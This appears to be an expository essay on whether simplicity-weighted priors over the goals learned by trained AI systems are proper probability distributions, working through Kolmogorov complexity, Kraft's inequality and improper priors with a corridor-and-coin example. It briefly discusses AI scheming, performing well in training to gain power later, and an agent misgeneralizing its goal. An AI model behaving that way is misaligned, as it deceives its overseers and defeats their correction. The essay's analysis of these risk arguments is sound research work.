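# When simplicity-weighted distributions over learned goals fail to be probability distributions

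## What it takes for weights on goals to be probabilities

A simplicity prior is a distribution that gives more weight to things with shorter descriptions. Philosophers and statisticians use such priors to choose between hypotheses, and AI researchers have adopted them to guess what goals a machine-learning system will pursue after training. They usually argue that training is more likely to produce goals of kind A than goals of kind B because A-goals are simpler or more numerous. This is a claim about probabilities, but the argument usually supplies only a weight for each goal, and weights can fail to be probabilities. Their total may be infinite, less than one, or impossible for any algorithm to compute.

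People make these comparisons because developers train a neural network by adjusting its numerical parameters until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it, and many different goals can lie behind the same good score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Simplicity is one suspected cause of such errors. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a condition under which a mathematical model of training favours a misaligned rule of behaviour over the best one, because the misaligned rule is simpler by a wide enough margin. Arguments about scheming, where an AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later, use the same style of reasoning.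 Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, worries that a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming.

### Goals, rewards and policies

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step until it reaches an end. In every training run, a coin lies in cell 5.

A policy, such as "always move right", specifies what the agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, here 1 for the step that touches the coin and 0 for any other. A utility function assigns a number to a whole course of events. It might add up the rewards, or it might give 1 to any run that finishes in cell 5, regardless of what is there. A learned goal is what the trained system is best described as pursuing. A reward function, a utility function,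 or a program that computes either one can represent it.

Two candidates for the learned goal are "touch the coin" and "reach the right end". Nothing during training distinguishes them. If the coin is then moved to cell 1, the policy "always move right" earns 0 by the coin function and 1 by the right-end function, so "reach the right end" is the better description.

It can be unclear which goal "best describes" an agent's behaviour, though. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition on which behaviour is directed at a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing this function" predicts the behaviour well. They object that goals can be described at any level of detail. A mouse heading for cheese may be after this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness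 objectively. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that any agent maximizes some utility function, namely the one that gives 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. This is a problem for arguments that rely on the number of goals. Splitting "reach the right end" into "reach it in an even number of steps" and "reach it in an odd number" turns one goal into two without changing anything in the world, so anyone making such an argument must first decide what counts as one goal.

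### What a probability measure requires

Suppose the goals are in a list, possibly an infinite one, and each has a weight. The weights form a probability measure if none is negative, if the weight of any collection of goals is the sum of its members' weights even when the collection is infinite (countable additivity), and if the total is exactly one. If the total is finite and nonzero but not one, dividing every weight by it gives probabilities. This step is called normalization, and it turns weights of 3 and 1 into probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

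Countable additivity rules out the most natural reading of "more numerous", which treats every goal as equally likely, when the list of goals is infinite. The probabilities must sum to 1, but they sum to infinity if every goal has the same positive probability, however small, and to zero if every goal has probability zero. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite in a way that calls for a measure rather than a count, but notes that a network on a real computer has only finitely many parameter settings, so a literal count is possible there. That is true, but the count is of networks rather than goals, and many networks may share a goal.

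A normalized measure can give equal probability to every infinite bitstring, even though there are too many to list. If a fair coin is tossed forever, every individual string has probability zero, and every opening stretch of *t* bits has probability 2^(−*t*). Probability is assigned to sets of strings. One participant in the comment thread under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* asserted that no such measure exists, which is true for finite bitstrings but not for infinite ones. For infinite bitstrings, *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) requires that the empty opening have probability one, and that the probability of any opening *x* equal the probability of *x* followed by 0 plus the probability of *x* followed by 1.

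### Programs and description length

Weighting goals by simplicity requires measuring the length of their descriptions. The standard approach is to treat each description as a program, which is a finite string of bits that runs on a universal machine (a computer that can run every program).

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, requires programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that a program's own bits determine where it ends. No valid program is therefore the beginning of another, so the set of valid programs is called prefix-free. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. Weighting each by 2^(−length) gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the total for a prefix-free set never exceeds one. The proof represents each program as the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions start with the program's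 bits. A program of length *L* has an interval of width 2^(−*L*); the program 10, for example, has the interval from 1/2 up to 3/4. Two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set do not overlap and their widths add up to at most one. The width of a program's interval is also the probability that fair coin tosses spell out that program.

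The prefix complexity *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs *x*. The weight of *x* is 2^(−*K*(*x*)), so each extra bit halves the weight. In the corridor, a utility function is a finite table of numbers, which a program can print. If the shortest program for "reach the right end" takes 10 bits and the shortest for "touch the coin" takes 14 (invented figures, smaller than real ones would be), their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, and the right-end goal has 16 times the weight of the coin goal.

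An object's simplicity is closely related to the number of programs that output it. The universal prior *m* gives an object the combined weight of all these programs. Bédard imagines an object with three programs of the minimum length *K* and four that are one bit longer. Its total weight is at least 5 × 2^(−*K*), five times the weight of a single shortest program. The coding theorem shows that one constant bounds this multiple for every object, so any object with a great many programs of moderate length also has a short one.

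### The choice of machine

All of these lengths depend on the machine. Let *U* and *V* be two universal machines. *V* can run any program written for *U* once it has an interpreter for *U*, and the interpreter has a fixed length. So *K* on *V* exceeds *K* on *U* by at most that length, and the same holds in the other direction. The two complexities therefore differ by at most *c* bits, where *c* is the same for every object. This is the invariance theorem. Bédard gives Lisp and Python as an example and treats the constant as irrelevant, since it is for long enough strings.

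The constant *c* cannot be ignored when comparing two particular goals, because the goals do not get longer. Suppose *c* is 10 bits, barely more than one character of text. The theorem then allows a machine on which "reach the right end" takes 20 bits and "touch the coin" takes 4, perhaps because that machine has a built-in instruction for coins. The odds would change from 16 to 1 for the right end to 65,536 to 1 for the coin. In general, changing the machine can multiply the odds between two goals by up to 2^(2*c*), and an interpreter for a real programming language is much longer than 10 bits.

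Sterkenburg calls the constant "not innocuous" for this reason. For two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as sequences get longer, but for a fixed sequence, the ratio between the probabilities can be anything, depending on the machines chosen. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with short Python programs. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, while printing ten zeros followed by endless ones takes a counter and several more lines, so all zeros looks like the simpler pattern. The order reverses on a machine with different basic operations, and nothing in the theory marks that machine as the unnatural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to average out the dependence on the choice of machine by letting universal machines emulate one another at random and weighting each by how often it came up. According to the abstract that Bédard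 reproduces, no stable weighting over all machines exists.

Carlsmith is unsure when the constant *c* matters to an argument about goals, and prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm. This ties the measure to something training has to work with, but Carlsmith leaves open how to count those parameters. Until someone works that out, the safest comparisons are between classes of goals whose weights differ greatly. Changing the machine raises or lowers the weight of any goal, and so of any class of goals, by a factor of at most 2^*c*. If *c* is 10 bits, a class that outweighs another by more than 2^20, about a million to one, stays ahead on both machines.

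### Three ways to fail

Weights can't be turned into probabilities by dividing by their total if that total is infinite. If the goals "collect exactly one coin", "collect exactly two coins" and so on without end each have weight 1, the weights add up to infinity, and dividing by infinity leaves every goal with zero.

Weights of this kind form an improper prior. Simplicity weights can also be improper if the programs are not self-delimiting. There are 2^*n* bitstrings of length *n*, each with weight 2^(−*n*), so if every string is a valid program, the weights for each length add up to 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Bédard recounts that Ray Solomonoff's first version of the universal prior had a worse form of this problem, in which even a single object *x* has infinite weight. Some program outputs *x* and ignores any bits that follow it, so every extension of that program also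 counts as a program for *x*.

The weights on goals can add up to less than one. Suppose a machine has only the four programs above. Program 0 prints the right-end table, 10 prints the coin table, 111 prints the table for "stay in the middle", and 110 runs forever without printing anything. The three goals get weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8. The remaining 1/8 is the weight of program 110, which doesn't correspond to any goal.

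An assignment like this is a semimeasure, in which the parts may sum to less than the whole; the missing 1/8 is its lost mass. For openings of endless sequences, the equation above becomes an inequality, and the two continuations of *x* may together have less weight than *x*. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* shows that they do under *M*, the version of the universal prior for sequences, so *M* is not a probability measure. Neth calls a semimeasure a "defective" probability measure and explains that this is a problem for a Bayesian because someone whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The weights 2^(−*K*) can also sum to less than 1 because they count only the shortest program for each output. If 111 were a second program that printed the right-end table, 2^(−*K*) would leave it out.

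No algorithm can compute the total of 2^(−*L*) over all programs that halt, where *L* is a program's length. If we run all programs in parallel and add each one's term when it halts, the running sum approaches the total, but there is no general way to tell how far below the total it still is.

On the four-program machine, a person could inspect 110 and see that it loops. No method does this for all programs on a universal machine. The total there is the halting probability Ω, the chance that a program made of coin tosses ever halts. Bédard shows that the first *n* binary digits of Ω would be enough to decide the halting problem for every program of *n* bits or fewer. Once the running sum matches those digits, any such program that is still running will never halt, because its weight would push the sum past them. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm decides the halting problem for all programs.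 Ω is therefore only lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approach it from below but can never determine how large the remaining error is.

*K* is also uncomputable. If some program computed it, another program could search through all strings and print the first one with complexity above 1,100 bits. If that program's fixed instructions took 1,000 bits, writing the number 1,100 in self-delimiting form would add about 21 more. A program of about 1,021 bits would then print a string whose shortest program is longer than 1,100 bits, which is a contradiction.

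An uncomputable total is still a definite number, so a probability that depends on it exists even if nobody can work it out, whereas no such probability exists if the total is infinite. A weighting can also fail in two ways at once. For example, the total of *m* on a universal machine is both below one and uncomputable.

### Why a ratio looks safer

Someone who says that A-goals are likelier than B-goals does not need the probability of either. Write *w*(A) and *w*(B) for the weights of the two classes and *Z* for the total. Normalization divides both by *Z*, and in the ratio *Z* cancels:

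P(A) / P(B) = (*w*(A)/*Z*) / (*w*(B)/*Z*) = *w*(A) / *w*(B).

An argument that uses only this quotient is a ratio-based argument, and at first sight none of the three failures affects it. With weight 1 on every coin-number goal, "one, two or three coins" outweighs "four coins" by 3 to 1, although the total is infinite. On the four-program machine, the right end outweighs the coin by 2 to 1 both before and after division by 7/8. And the argument does not require computing *Z*, even if *Z* is uncomputable.

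The cancellation works only under three conditions. First, both classes must have finite weight, and B's must not be zero. "An even number of coins" and "an odd number of coins" each have infinite weight, so their ratio is undefined. Second, the unknown factor must be the same on both sides. This is true of *Z* but not of the machine constant, since a new machine may shorten one goal and lengthen the other. Third, the unsettled part of the total must not contain weight that belongs to A or B. Suppose the program 110 turns out not to loop, and prints the coin table after a very long run. The coin's weight then rises from 1/4 to 3/8, and the odds for the right end drop from 2 to 1 to 4 to 3. The later steps test whether weights on learned goals meet these conditions, starting with which goals are on the list.

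## Choosing the set of goals and checking that the weights have a finite total

Anyone who calls one kind of goal more likely than another has to specify the set of goals being considered. In the corridor, this set might contain a few dozen reward functions, every reward function that a finite program can describe, or every way of assigning real numbers to the five cells. Equal probabilities are always possible on a finite list but never on an infinite one. They are sometimes possible on an uncountable set, which is too large to list.

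### Finite sets

Suppose each of the five cells has a reward of 0 or 1. There are 2^5 = 32 such reward functions, so any non-negative weights on them have a finite total. Dividing each weight by that total gives probabilities, unless every weight is zero.

The weights on a finite list of goals always have a finite total, but the probabilities depend on how many reward levels the list allows. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, there are four combinations of rewards at the left and right ends. One gives more reward at the right and two give the same at both, so under equal weights indifference is twice as likely as a preference for the right. With ten reward levels there are 100 combinations, of which 45 give more reward at the right and 10 are ties, so a preference for the right is 4.5 times as likely as indifference. Both calculations are correct, so an argument that counts goals on a finite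 list needs a reason for choosing that list. The precision at which a computer stores numbers would be a reason, but one based on the hardware.

### All finite descriptions

If a goal may have any finite description, there are infinitely many possible goals, which we can list by the length of their strings (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on). No uniform distribution exists on this list. If every goal had the same positive probability ε, any collection of more than 1/ε goals would have a total above one. If every goal had probability zero, the total would be zero, and only this case relies on countable additivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* describes how Bruno de Finetti gave up that rule to keep a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number. He required additivity only for finite collections, so every ticket can have probability zero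 while the whole lottery has probability one. As the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* points out, any finite set of tickets then has probability zero too.

This is a serious drawback in an argument about goals. Only finitely many goals have descriptions shorter than a billion bits, so the learned goal would be longer than that with probability one, and the same holds for any other length. The odds between two particular goals would be zero divided by zero. The weaker rule also allows more than one "uniform" distribution. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) mentions three families of candidates. One family extends the limiting frequency of a set along the number line, another stays the same when every number moves up by one, and the third gives equal probability to every remainder after division by a given number.

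In *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (2004), Bartha accepts that countable additivity plausibly fails for this lottery, but argues that such cases are exceptional and that philosophers can treat them separately. There is little reason to count learned goals among the exceptions, because nothing about training suggests that all finite descriptions are equally likely to be drawn.

### Infinite bit sequences and real-valued rewards

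An infinite bit sequence can also represent a goal. We number all the finite histories an agent could have and set bit *k* to 1 if history *k* satisfies the goal, and to 0 otherwise. The coin-flip measure, which treats each bit as a fair coin flip, gives every opening of *t* bits the probability 2^(−*t*). It meets both of Sterkenburg's conditions, because the empty opening has probability 2^0 = 1 and the two one-bit continuations of any *t*-bit opening have probability 2^(−*t*−1) each, which add up to 2^(−*t*). For example, the set of goals satisfied by each of the first three histories has probability 1/8.

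A single infinite sequence has probability zero because it cannot be more probable than its first *t* bits, and the probability of those bits approaches zero as *t* grows. These zeros do not make the total probability zero, because countable additivity only lets us add probabilities over a list, and no list contains all the sequences.

Programs can be put in a list, and each sequence they print has probability zero under the coin-flip measure, so all of these sequences together also have probability zero. The odds between any two computable goals are therefore zero over zero. The measure works for classes of goals defined by finitely many bits, such as the goals that approve the first three histories, but it cannot rank individual programs by simplicity.

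Real-valued rewards also allow a uniform probability distribution. If each cell's reward can be any number between 0 and 1, the possible reward functions fill a five-dimensional box of volume one, so volume can serve as the probability. The right end then has a higher reward than the left with probability 1/2, and a tie has probability zero. When rewards could only be 0 or 1, a tie was twice as likely as a higher reward at the right end.

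Without a cap on the rewards, no uniform distribution exists. The number line divides into an infinite list of intervals of length one, and a uniform distribution would have to give each the same probability. Those probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of one. A cap does little harm, since dividing all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

The choice of scale matters more. If the reward is uniform between 0 and 1, it falls below 1/2 with probability 1/2. If its square is uniform instead, that probability is 1/4, because the reward is below 1/2 exactly when its square is below 1/4.

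### Why favouring short descriptions is not enough

Because the list of finite descriptions is infinite, the weights have to fall as descriptions get longer. Giving each string of *n* bits the weight 2^(−*n*) does not make them fall fast enough. The weights of all strings of a given length then add up to 1, so the total over all lengths is infinite, as it was for programs that are not self-delimiting.

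Ignoring strings longer than some limit *N* gives a finite total of *N* + 1, counting the empty string, and each length then has probability 1/(*N* + 1). With a limit of 99 bits, the strings shorter than 10 bits have a combined probability of 10%. With a limit of 999 bits they have 1%, and the figure keeps falling towards zero as the limit rises. Any given short goal is more likely than any given long one, but the learned goal is probably long because there are so many more long goals. Showing that each short goal is more likely than each long one is therefore not enough to show that training tends to produce simple goals.

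Most of those long goals don't have short descriptions, either. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) bounds the number of strings that a machine can compress. Fewer than 2^(*n*−7) bitstrings are shorter than *n* − 7 bits, so less than 1% of the strings of length *n* can have descriptions that short. A typical draw from the truncated list is therefore a long string with almost no pattern.

The same failure occurs with whole numbers. The string in place *i* on the list has roughly log₂ *i* bits, so its weight of 2^(−*n*) is within a factor of two of 1/*i*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and *Integer Distributions* concludes that weights proportional to 1/*i* cannot be a proper distribution. Weights of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) do form a proper distribution, because their total is 1. Each weight equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1), so the sum is 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 + …, and everything after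 the initial 1 cancels. Under these weights, the empty string has probability 1/2, the two one-bit strings together have 1/4, the four two-bit strings together have 1/8, and so on.

### Paying for the end of the description

A string's plain length leaves out the information about where the string ends. Bédard notes that a machine reading a plain program recognizes the blank after the last bit, so the blank acts as an uncounted third symbol. A self-delimiting code includes the information about where the string ends in the bits.

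*Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) uses a simple code of this kind. It encodes a string *x* of *n* bits as *n* ones, then a zero, then *x*. The empty string becomes 0, the string 1 becomes 101, and the string 01 becomes 11001. A reader counts the ones before the first zero, then reads that many bits after it. The stream 101110010 therefore splits only into 101, 11001 and 0, which decode to 1, 01 and the empty string.

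The codeword for *x* has 2*n* + 1 bits, so we now give *x* the weight 2^(−(2*n*+1)). The combined weight of all the strings of length *n* is

2^*n* × 2^(−(2*n*+1)) = 2^(−(*n*+1)),

and the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. These are the same shares per length as under 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

The repair changes the odds between individual goals as well as the total. Under plain lengths, a 10-bit description outweighs a 14-bit one by 2^4 = 16 to 1. Their codewords have 21 and 29 bits, so the odds are now 2^8 = 256 to 1. Other repairs do not change these particular odds. Bédard gives a more compact code, which writes the number *n* in binary and uses the ones only to indicate how many digits that number has. A string of 1,000 bits then takes 1,019 bits instead of 2,001. Descriptions of 10 and 14 bits take 17 and 21, so the odds are again 16 to 1, and the weights over all non-empty strings still add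 up to exactly one.

Both codes yield proper simplicity priors, and both are compatible with the claim that training favours simple goals, but they assign very different probabilities to long descriptions. The probability that *x* has at least 1,024 bits is 2^(−1,024) under the simple code and 1/1,024 under the economical one.

### The Kraft inequality

The Kraft inequality limits how short the codewords can be in any code of this kind. If the codewords have lengths *L*₁, *L*₂, …, then the sum 2^(−*L*₁) + 2^(−*L*₂) + … is at most one. A short codeword takes up more of this total because it rules out every longer word that begins with it. The codeword 0 takes up half. If the sum is exactly one, as it is for the simple code, no other codeword can be added.

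Bédard also proves the converse, that a prefix-free code exists for any list of lengths within the budget. We can build one by sorting the lengths from shortest to longest and laying their intervals, each of width 2^(−*L*), side by side, starting at 0. The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 yield the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The lengths 1, 1 and 2 have widths that add up to 1.25, and no prefix-free code has these lengths, because the two codewords of length 1 would be 0 and 1, and every longer string begins with one of them. Brockway McMillan showed that the same budget applies to any code in which every sequence of codewords can be read in only one way, so a different method of marking where words end does not avoid the limit.

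The converse implies that every proper distribution over a list of goals, however strange, is a simplicity prior for some code, to within a factor of two. Rounding −log₂ of each positive probability up to a whole number gives lengths that satisfy Kraft's inequality, so some prefix-free code has those lengths. For example, if the distribution gives probability 1/2 to "touch the coin, but only on Tuesdays", that goal has a one-bit codeword. Calling a prior a simplicity prior therefore means little unless the code was chosen for independent reasons.

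### How strong the bias must be

There is no particular reason why training should halve a goal's weight for each extra bit. A more general rule gives a codeword of length *L* the weight 2^(−*aL*), where *a* measures the strength of the bias. At *a* = 1 each extra bit halves the weight, and at *a* = 1/2 it takes two extra bits to do so. Under the simple code, the strings of length *n* have a combined weight of

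2^*n* × 2^(−*a*(2*n*+1)) = 2^(−*a*) × 2^((1−2*a*)*n*).

Each additional bit in *x* multiplies the combined weight of all strings of that length by 2^(1−2*a*). If *a* is greater than 1/2, this factor is less than one and the sum over all lengths is 2^(−*a*) / (1 − 2^(1−2*a*)). If *a* is exactly 1/2, every length adds about 0.71, so the sum is infinite. If *a* is less than 1/2, each length adds more than the one before, so the sum is also infinite.

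| Strength *a* | Total weight | Average length of *x* after normalization | Probability that *x* has 10 bits or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.4 bits | 3.1% |
| 0.6 | 5.10 | 6.7 bits | 25% |
| 0.51 | 51.0 | 71.6 bits | 87% |
| 0.5 or less | infinite | none | none |

A weighting can therefore have a finite total and still be of little use for predicting a simple goal. At *a* = 0.51, for example, most of the probability belongs to long descriptions.

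The threshold of 1/2 comes from the code, which uses nearly half of each codeword for ones that encode the length. There are therefore far fewer codewords of each length than bitstrings, so even a weak bias toward simplicity makes the total finite. The economical code has much less padding. Its weights add up to one at *a* = 1, but to infinity for any smaller *a*. At *a* = 0.99, for example, the strings of exactly 10,000 bits have a combined weight of more than 2^73.

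Prefix complexity *K*, the length of the shortest self-delimiting program, has the same threshold. A universal machine can run a decoder for the economical code, so *K*(*x*) exceeds the length of *x*'s codeword by at most a constant. For any fixed positive *a*, each weight 2^(−*aK*(*x*)) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the weight based on codeword length. Those weights have an infinite total for every *a* below 1, so the total of 2^(−*aK*) is infinite too. At *a* = 1, the total is at most 1 by the Kraft inequality.

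*A Generalization of Chaitin's Halting Probability Ω and Halting Self-Similar Sets* (Tadaki, 2002) proves the corresponding result for programs. The halting probability Ω is defined by a sum of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is program length. Tadaki replaced *L* with *L*/*D*, so that *D* corresponds to 1/*a*, and showed that the sum is finite when *D* is at most 1 and infinite when *D* is greater.

The proof that the sum is infinite is by contradiction. Suppose the sum were finite for some computable *D* above 1. Its first *n* binary digits would then be enough to find every halting program of up to *Dn* bits. Another program could run all of these and print a string that none of them outputs, so the string's complexity must be more than *Dn*. But that program needs only the *n* digits and a constant amount of other information, so the string's complexity can't be much more than *n*, which is less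 than *Dn* for large *n*.

Restricting attention to a narrower family of goals does not make the total weight finite when *a* is below 1, provided that the family is infinite and some program can list it. Tadaki notes that the sum still diverges for *D* above 1 on any such set, so the goals "collect exactly one coin", "collect exactly two coins" and so on have infinite total weight. Changing the machine doesn't make the total finite either, because it changes each value of *K* by a bounded number of bits and therefore the total by a bounded factor. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that raising any universal prior to a power below 1 gives an infinite sum.

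If training lowers a goal's weight by a factor of only 1.9 per bit of *K*, the weights on the full list of goals have an infinite total, so no goal has a probability, although the odds between any two goals are still defined. The usual factor of 2 is the smallest that gives a finite total. Even with that factor, Tadaki (2008) shows that the sum of *K* × 2^(−*K*) over all strings diverges, so the expected complexity of a goal is infinite. The strength of the simplicity bias in real networks has to be measured.

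A prior can fall very slowly and still have a finite total. In *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, Rissanen (1983) constructed such a prior for choosing statistical models by the number of bits needed to write down the data. It is based on a code that sends a whole number's length before the number, the length of that length before the length, and so on. The full message for *i* takes about log₂ *i* + log₂ log₂ *i* + … bits, where the sum stops when the terms are no longer positive. The prior probability of *i* is 2 to the power of minus this sum, divided by a constant of about 2.865.

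For *i* = 65,536, the logarithms add up to 16 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 23 bits, and the probability is about 1 in 24 million. Weights of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) would make it about 1 in 4.3 billion. Rissanen's prior is close to 1/*i*, which has an infinite total, but the extra logarithms are just enough to keep its total finite. Someone who numbers goals from simplest to most complex can use this prior to assume very little about how quickly complex goals become unlikely.

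### Checking a proposed weighting

These steps check whether the weights in an argument about goals have a finite total:

1. Say what counts as one goal, and whether the set is finite, an infinite list, or too large to list.
2. For a finite set, add up the weights, then repeat the calculation with a finer or coarser list to see whether the conclusion changes.
3. For a set too large to list, check that the whole set has a finite, nonzero measure, name the scale on which the measure is uniform, and ask only about classes with positive probability.
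4. For an infinite list, group the goals by description length and multiply the number of goals in each group by the weight of one. The total is infinite if the group weights do not shrink towards zero. It is finite if each group weighs at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of the group before. If they shrink more slowly than that, compare them with 1/*n*, which has an infinite sum, and 1/*n*², which has a finite one.
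5. If the lengths come from a prefix-free code and the weight at least halves with each bit, the Kraft inequality already guarantees a finite total. With a weaker bias, go back to the group weights, and for *K* over an infinite set that a program can list, expect the total to be infinite.

For example, suppose someone describes goals in English with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, allows any sequence of words, and proposes that each extra word makes a goal half as likely. There are 1,000^*n* descriptions of *n* words, each with weight 2^(−*n*), so the one-word descriptions have a combined weight of 500, the two-word descriptions 250,000, the three-word descriptions 125 million, and so on. The total over all lengths is infinite. With a fixed penalty per word, the total is finite only if each extra word divides the weight by more than 1,000. Dividing by 2,000 gives combined weights of 1/2, 1/4,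 1/8 and so on, which add up to one.

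## Comparing goals when the total weight is infinite

If the weights on a list of goals sum to infinity, no goal has a probability, but some comparisons between goals still have definite answers. Suppose again that every string of *n* bits describes a goal and has weight 2^(−*n*), so that each length adds 1 to the total. Statisticians have used such improper priors for decades, and we can use their rules to tell which comparisons are valid.

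### Conditioning on a class with finite weight

In 1955, Alfréd Rényi proposed a theory of probability that starts from conditional probabilities. Write μ(A) for the combined weight of the goals in class A. In Rényi's theory,

P(A given B) = μ(A and B) / μ(B)

whenever μ(B) is positive and finite. The total over all goals can be infinite because it does not appear in the formula.

The strings of each length have a total weight of 1, so the strings of up to 3 bits, including the empty one, have a combined weight of 4. The string 0 has weight 1/2, which is one eighth of that. If the learned goal has at most 3 bits, it is therefore the string 0 with probability 1/8.

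These probabilities have to agree with one another. The strings of at most one bit have total weight 2, so the string 0 has probability 1/4 given that the goal is one of them. In the larger class, the string 0 has probability 1/8 and the strings of at most one bit have probability 1/2, so the conditional probability is again (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4.

*Improper posteriors are not improper* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2017) uses Rényi's theory to make sense of a uniform distribution on the entire number line. It treats this distribution as a family of ordinary uniform distributions, one for each interval from −*n* to *n*. Each gives the right probabilities for someone who learns that the number lies in its interval.

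Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2010), in *Improper Priors Are Not Improper*, reach a closely related theory by dropping the standard axiom that sets the total probability to 1. Statisticians had long used improper priors in Bayes' theorem and obtained sensible answers, although the usual proof assumes a proper prior. Taraldsen and Lindqvist's version of the theorem covers improper priors too, but it only allows conditioning on a quantity whose possible values can be divided into countably many groups, each with finite weight. Description length meets this condition because each length has weight 1. Given that the goal has 5 bits, each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The parity of the length does not meet the condition, because the even lengths and the odd lengths each have infinite total weight.

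Harremoës (2025), in *Improper Priors via Expectation Measures*, gives these conditional probabilities a physical interpretation. Suppose goals arrive at random times, each at an average rate per second equal to its weight. Strings of up to 3 bits arrive four times a second on average, and the string 0 arrives once every two seconds, so the first of these strings to arrive is 0 with probability 1/8. If strings of every length are allowed, infinitely many goals arrive in any interval, however brief, so none of them is first. The probability of 1/8 is therefore useful only to someone who has a separate reason to think that the learned goal is at most 3 bits long.

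### When both classes have infinite weight

Rényi's rule gives no odds between goals with even-length descriptions and goals with odd-length ones. A cutoff that ignores strings longer than *N* bits seems to solve this. The two classes then have equal weight when *N* is odd, and the even class has 1 more unit of weight when *N* is even, so the odds approach 1 to 1 as *N* grows.

Suppose instead that we list the lengths in the order 0, 2, 1, 4, 6, 3, 8, 10, 5 and so on, with two even lengths for each odd one. Every length still appears exactly once, but the odds of an even length approach 2 to 1. An order like this could arise in practice. If even-length descriptions take one second per bit to run and odd-length ones take two, a time limit of *T* seconds allows even lengths up to *T* and odd lengths up to *T*/2, so the odds are again about 2 to 1.

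Even with a cutoff on length, some ratios do not converge as the cutoff grows. Let class A contain the lengths 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on, and let class B contain the lengths in between. At a cutoff of 15 bits, the weights are 5 for A and 10 for B. At 31 bits they are 21 and 10, and at 63 bits they are 21 and 42. The odds of A to B keep swinging between about 2 to 1 and 1 to 2.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes, whom Norton quotes in *Infinite Lottery Machines*, held that the probability that a whole number is even can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on the limiting process. Jaynes concluded that an infinite set should not be used in probability theory until someone specifies the sequence of finite sets that leads to it. Norton objects that this rule would exclude real scientific problems. Some cosmological theories imply infinitely many "pocket universes" with no preferred order,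 and physicists want to know which kinds are typical.

### A fair lottery with infinitely many tickets

Each length has weight 1, so the lengths are like tickets in a fair infinite lottery. Norton defines fairness as label independence: the chances stay the same however we rearrange the numbers on the tickets. He argues that the chances in such a lottery break even the rule that probabilities of finitely many separate outcomes add up.

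We can divide the tickets into four classes: 1, 5, 9 and so on; 2, 6, 10 and so on; 3, 7, 11 and so on; and 4, 8, 12 and so on. Because all four are infinite, we can exchange the labels of any two one for one. The four classes must therefore have equal chances, and if chances add up, each has probability 1/4. The odd and even tickets must have equal chances for the same reason. But we could also move the odd labels onto the first class and the even labels onto the other three combined. The first class would then have the same chance as the other three together, so its probability would be 1/2 instead of 1/4.

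Norton proposes that we stop treating these chances as probabilities. Instead, every infinite set of tickets that leaves out infinitely many others has the same chance, which he calls "as likely as not". The even-numbered tickets, for example, have the same chance as those numbered with powers of ten. Finite sets can still have chances in proportion to their size, so Rényi's ratios still hold for them. The theory is of little use in an argument about infinite classes of goals, because it never ranks one class above another if each leaves out infinitely many goals.

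*Fair Infinite Lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) gives up label independence instead. It describes a standard method that keeps the tickets in numerical order and defines the probability of a set as the limit of its share of the first *n* tickets as *n* grows. The even numbers then have probability 1/2. Norton replies that this answers a different question, because the lottery now has a preferred order. A preferred order may be acceptable in an argument about goals, but whoever makes the argument has to defend it. Ordering goals by length is natural if simplicity is what matters, and ordering them by running time is natural if computing power limits training.

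It is also doubtful that training could be a lottery of this kind. Norton (2019), in *How NOT to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, argues that nobody can build one from ordinary randomizers such as dice or spinning pointers, because either the machine works with probability zero or nobody can read its result. Training's randomness also comes from ordinary sources, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. An infinite total is therefore better read as a sign that the model of training is incomplete than as a description of how often training produces each goal.

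### Finite additivity and its cost

De Finetti's finitely additive lottery keeps more of ordinary probability than Norton's theory does, since the even tickets can still have probability 1/2. Rényi's approach is almost the reverse of de Finetti's, because it compares finite sets but not infinite ones.

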